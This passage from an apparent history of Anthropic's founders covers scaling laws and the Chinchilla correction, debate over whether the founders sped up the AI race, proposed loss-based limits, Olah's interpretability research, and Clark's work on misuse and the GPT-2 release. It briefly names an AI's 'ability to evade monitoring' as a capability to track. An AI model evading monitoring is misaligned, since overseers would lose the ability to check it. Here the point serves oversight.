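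- Kaplan and McCandlish made the original prediction that a giant language model would keep improving. They used scaling laws to guide its size and the amount of text, and studied how models learn from examples in a prompt.
- Clark led the analysis of social effects, including bias and the broader impact of the technology.

Directories list Brown as the lead engineer on GPT-3. The contribution statement in the GPT-3 paper does not use that title, but it lists him first among the seven people who built the large models and their training systems.

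The future founders led the GPT-3 project and supplied much of its theory, but several people who stayed at OpenAI when the founders left were just as necessary. Radford had been the first to show that language models could do few-shot learning, and Ilya Sutskever was an early advocate of making such models larger. Prafulla Dhariwal wrote an early version of the code and found ways to save memory, Scott Gray made the calculations run faster on the chips, and Nick Ryder worked with Brown and Mann on the systems and the experiments.

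### The 2022 correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times larger, instead of 5.4 times, and train on 3.2 times as much text.

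To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, and outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's training compute would have been enough to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That model would probably have been better, and it would have cost less than a third as much to run.

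Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers usually lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they were. The distortion was greatest at small compute budgets, where it favoured small models, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of the 2020 models were also very small.

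Later researchers found other causes. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), traced much of the gap to how the 2020 team counted parameters. The team had left out those that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced the 2020 result, then removed the discrepancy by counting the compute in the network's last layer, shortening the opening phase of training for small models, and tuning the settings separately for each model size. They found that the learning-rate schedule was not essential.

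*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questioned the margins of error that Hoffmann and colleagues reported in the Chinchilla paper. Neither dispute overturned the more basic 2020 finding that loss falls predictably as models grow.

### Whether the founders sped up the race

The founders left OpenAI partly over how it was handling GPT-3, and they have warned about competition between AI companies ever since. An obvious objection is that they did a lot to start that competition.

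Hoffmann and colleagues provide good evidence for the objection, though they were not writing about it. They attribute the rush to build larger models to the 2020 scaling laws and observe that many laboratories also followed GPT-3's training setup. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. Other laboratories had copied even the mistake, which they would be unlikely to have made if they had worked out the method themselves.

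In the founders' defence, the race to build larger models had begun before GPT-3. The largest language models grew from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, when Microsoft held the record. Someone else would probably have reached GPT-3's size before long. But some researchers were arguing in 2020 that further scaling was not the way forward, and Amodei has said that when he first saw the trend, in 2019, he thought it had only a 50% chance of continuing. If the founders claim credit for seeing the trend early, it is harder to argue that others would have done the same thing at the same time. They probably sped up the race rather than caused it, though nobody can say by how much.

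Anthropic's main reply, in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), was that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and methods that work on small models may fail on large ones. GPT-3's arithmetic supports the first reason. The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions only about half the time and longer ones rarely, so anyone who had studied only that model could easily have concluded that language models were bad at arithmetic. Anthropic's first alignment paper likewise found that the effects of its techniques changed with model size.

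This reply justifies studying large models, but it does not by itself justify publishing how to build them or trying to build the best one. Anthropic partly accepted this, saying in the same document that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable and that it had held back an early version of Claude in 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch, although the company never made a firm public promise. Any such intention did not last. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that some of that year's Claude models had pushed the frontier forward.

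### Loss as a speed limit

By then the measure at the centre of the 2020 paper had become part of a proposal to slow the race down. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of his company's models since GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. (Perplexity is another way to express loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.)

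*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but argued that it would make a poor limit on its own, because it measures only how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Much of current models' capability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows.

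His examples, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists, show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876, yet scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. (Companies measure these losses on their own computer code, so the figures are not comparable with those from 2020, or between companies.)

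Kaplan also objected that a company could shift its figure by changing how it trains or tests a model. He added that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic was also concerned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

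In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He found that among models whose parameters anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the pace of the best such models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would slow progress that much, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

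A limit based on compute would also be awkward. McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or less than about 320 times as many as GPT-3. Under the 2020 scaling law, a 320-fold increase in compute alone would lower the loss by only about a quarter.

This is all consistent with Amodei's old memo, which already listed reinforcement learning among the objectives worth scaling. He told Patel that reinforcement learning results now improve steadily with more training, as pretraining results did. Kaplan would therefore track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

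## Chris Olah's interpretability research and Jack Clark's policy work

Chris Olah spent his years at Google and OpenAI trying to find out how models arrive at their predictions, since a model's loss measures only how well it predicts. Jack Clark wanted governments and the public to have better information about what AI systems could do, and he helped decide how much OpenAI should publish.

### Olah: looking inside neural networks

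Olah's best-known method at Google was feature visualisation, which he and two colleagues described in 2017 in Distill, the journal he had just co-founded. An image-recognition network consists of layers of units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer before it by weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Feature visualisation starts with a picture of noise and changes its pixels, keeping the trained weights fixed, until a chosen unit responds strongly. If the picture fills with curves, the unit probably detects curves.

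At OpenAI, his team moved on to how units work together. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay for Distill, made three claims about neural networks:

- Networks are built from meaningful features, such as "curve" or "wheel". A feature is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, and is often just a single unit.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read these circuits as algorithms.
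- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into categories. One unit in its middle layers detects cars, using detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Each connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The grid for windows has positive weights at the top, so a window there excites the car detector. The grid for wheels has positive weights at the bottom, where the grid for car bodies is also strongest. The car detector therefore responds most to windows above bodywork and wheels, and would respond much less to the same parts in the wrong places.

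In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the information about cars across several units that mainly detect dogs, and has no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and thought it allowed a network to hold more features than it has units. A layer of n units has only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles, and features stored along these interfere only slightly. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same photograph.

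Some units respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this unit produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, rather than anything cats and cars have in common. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent 25 different relationships. Olah and colleagues called such units a major challenge for their approach and had only tentative ideas for dealing with them.

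### The evidence for circuits

Their most thorough case was a family of units that detect curves, each at a different angle. They tested these units in seven ways.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Generate an image that excites the unit | The image contains curves |
| Find the photographs that excite it most | They show curves at the expected angle |
| Present artificial curves | It responds near the expected angle, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners |
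| Rotate a photograph that excites it | Its response fades, and the unit for the next angle takes over |
| Read the weights leading into it | They combine simpler curve and line detectors along the arc |
| Find the later units that use it | They detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Write a new set of weights by hand | The handmade detector behaves much like the original |

The handmade detector is the most convincing evidence, because a wrong explanation of the circuit would be unlikely to produce a working copy. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the tests do not rule out that a curve detector occasionally responds to something else.

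Curves are also an easy case, since anyone might guess that an image network detects them. Less predictably, the team found units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody on the team had expected these units, so the researchers were not finding only what they looked for.

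A bigger weakness is that Olah and colleagues presented so few cases. "Zoom In" covers three kinds of feature and three circuits, all from one network, after thousands of hours of study in which the researchers chose which units to examine. They wrote that the typical unit is understandable, but did not support this with a count from a random sample. The evidence for universality was weaker still. They had seen two kinds of simple feature recur across several image networks, called this evidence "anecdotal", and had not yet shown that whole circuits recur.

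They labelled all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. Some people complained that interpretability was too qualitative to be science, and the essay's answer was that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too. That is true, but plenty of qualitative research leads nowhere. Their better answer was that anyone can test a claim about a circuit, because a correct explanation should predict what happens when someone edits the weights. They admitted that such claims cover only a tiny part of what a network does.

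Olah began this line of research in 2018 and wrote most of the essay, but Nick Cammarata did the detailed work on curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) is the fuller study promised in the essay, with Olah as last author.

### Circuits in language models

At Anthropic, Olah applied the approach to language. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied very small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olah was the corresponding author, and the other 24 authors included Ben Mann and every other co-founder except Daniela Amodei.

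A Transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers contain "heads", which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. MLP layers process each token separately. Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, so they studied models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses both kinds.

A model with no attention layers can learn only which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with one attention layer can also use an earlier token, and most of the heads in these models specialised in copying. The weights also explained a strange mistake. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The current word, "in" or "at", affects how much the head attends to "keep", but what the head adds to the prediction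 depends on "keep" alone, so it has to raise the probabilities of "mind" and "bay" together.

Models with two attention layers developed a more powerful mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. For example, if a story mentions the Dursleys, the model might split the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". When "D" appears again, an induction head searches for the earlier "D", finds that "urs" followed it, and makes "urs" more likely to come next. This takes two layers because a head in the first layer must label each token with the one before it so that the induction head can search for a token labelled "D".

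To check this explanation, the researchers gave a model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still found the right places to copy from, though ordinary word patterns could not have helped. Induction heads are a simple example of learning from a prompt, which GPT-3 had shown on a much larger scale.

Elhage and colleagues reported finding induction heads in large models too, but MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard Transformer. Even their simplest results were hard to take in as a whole, because one of the tables that describe a single head has about 2.5 billion entries when written out in full.

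By 2025, researchers could trace some of the reasoning in a commercial model. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", a team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activates features for Texas and then answers "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

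Other researchers questioned how useful such tools were. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 paper, later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 his team tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating features in superposition, and found them worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. Interpretability could help explain particular answers, but it could not show that a whole model was safe.

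### Clark: misuse and the release of GPT-2

Clark started his weekly newsletter, Import AI, in 2016. It summarises new research, explains why it might matter to society, and usually ends with a short piece of science fiction. *Jack Clark*, an OECD profile written while he was at OpenAI, credited the newsletter with more than ten thousand expert readers. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a more recent profile from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, puts the newsletter's readership above 100,000.

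Clark also worked on the misuse of AI, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", co-written by Olah, had deliberately left out. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considers how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI within about five years. The report lists its 26 authors in order of contribution, with Clark third and Dario Amodei last. It covers digital attacks, physical attacks such as those with drones, and political uses such as surveillance and propaganda. One concern was that scammers, who could send a crude message to thousands of people or a carefully researched one to a few, might use AI to send carefully researched messages to thousands.

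Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks before publishing. OpenAI had to weigh such risks a year later with GPT-2. In February 2019, it announced the model in *Better language models and their implications*, which Clark co-wrote, but withheld the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

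| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, to help others detect the model's writing |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a model agreement for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

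This schedule was not part of the original announcement, which promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI introduced "staged release" in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark et al., 2019) explained that each stage gave the company time to study a smaller model before releasing a larger one. Four universities and research centres also studied the model. In November, OpenAI reported that readers at one of them, Cornell, had rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A weakness of this comparison is that small increases can add up over several releases. The 355-million-parameter model had scored 6.07.

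Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. In posts that Packt Hub republished, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told Clark that OpenAI was hyping its work, spreading fear and making the research harder to reproduce. Clark replied in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that people who build artificial general intelligence will need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI had to create some because few existed.

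His reply is a good reason to run a trial even on a model that may turn out to be harmless, but it does not address the complaint about hype. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

Withholding GPT-2 could only delay its spread. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) estimated that training a copy would cost about $100,000. He welcomed the time to prepare, but noted that a foreign government could easily afford this and many of the people trying to detect its propaganda could not. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

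OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, but it was mostly monitoring public forums, where a capable government would be unlikely to discuss its plans. Solaiman and colleagues noted that several governments had already experimented with the model.

Other developers have since tried staged release, though it works only if the unreleased version stays private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service. The model's weights leaked 12 days later.

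### Clark: measuring AI

The GPT-2 announcement also urged governments to track what AI systems could do. Clark was already helping to do this through Stanford's AI Index. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the project and recruited Clark to its steering committee, along with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Ray Perrault. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), the first edition tracked at least 18 measures, including research papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings and performance on tasks such as speech recognition. It found that the annual number of AI papers had grown about ninefold in 20 years. Shoham acknowledged that the data was too focused on the United States.

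Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Clark as a founding member in 2017, co-chair from 2019 to 2024, and now emeritus, but HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still lists him on the steering committee.

During Clark's first year at Anthropic, he and Whittlestone wrote *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments should measure AI themselves, since a university index depends largely on data that others choose to share. One of their examples was face recognition. In 2018, researchers found that several companies' systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. A US government agency then tested more than a hundred systems and found similar disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously because companies keep updating their products.

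They also wanted governments to watch research before it reached the market. They cited work by Clark's fellow founders, using the scaling laws as evidence that some progress is predictable and "AI and Compute" as a way to follow it. They predicted that if governments did nothing, officials would be caught by surprise and pass hurried laws, and companies would fund measurement that served their own interests.

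Under their proposal, governments would test only what companies already sold, with no more access than an ordinary customer. That was enough to check a face recognition product, but not to learn about a dangerous model still inside a laboratory. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It calls for laws requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of computer hardware, and for protection for employees who raise concerns.

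Clark now leads Anthropic's own attempt to fill this gap. According to Ekpotu (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on 11 March 2026 and made Clark its Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the institute began with about 30 people. They came from three existing teams, which tested the limits of Anthropic's models, studied how people use them, and tracked their effects on the economy. Anthropic promised that the institute would report candidly, using information that only the developers of the most advanced models have.

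Whittlestone and Clark's proposal would not have given governments that access. But the institute belongs to the company whose models it studies, and the two had warned in their 2021 paper against leaving measurement to the industry. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how candid the institute's reports are unless they can check the underlying data.
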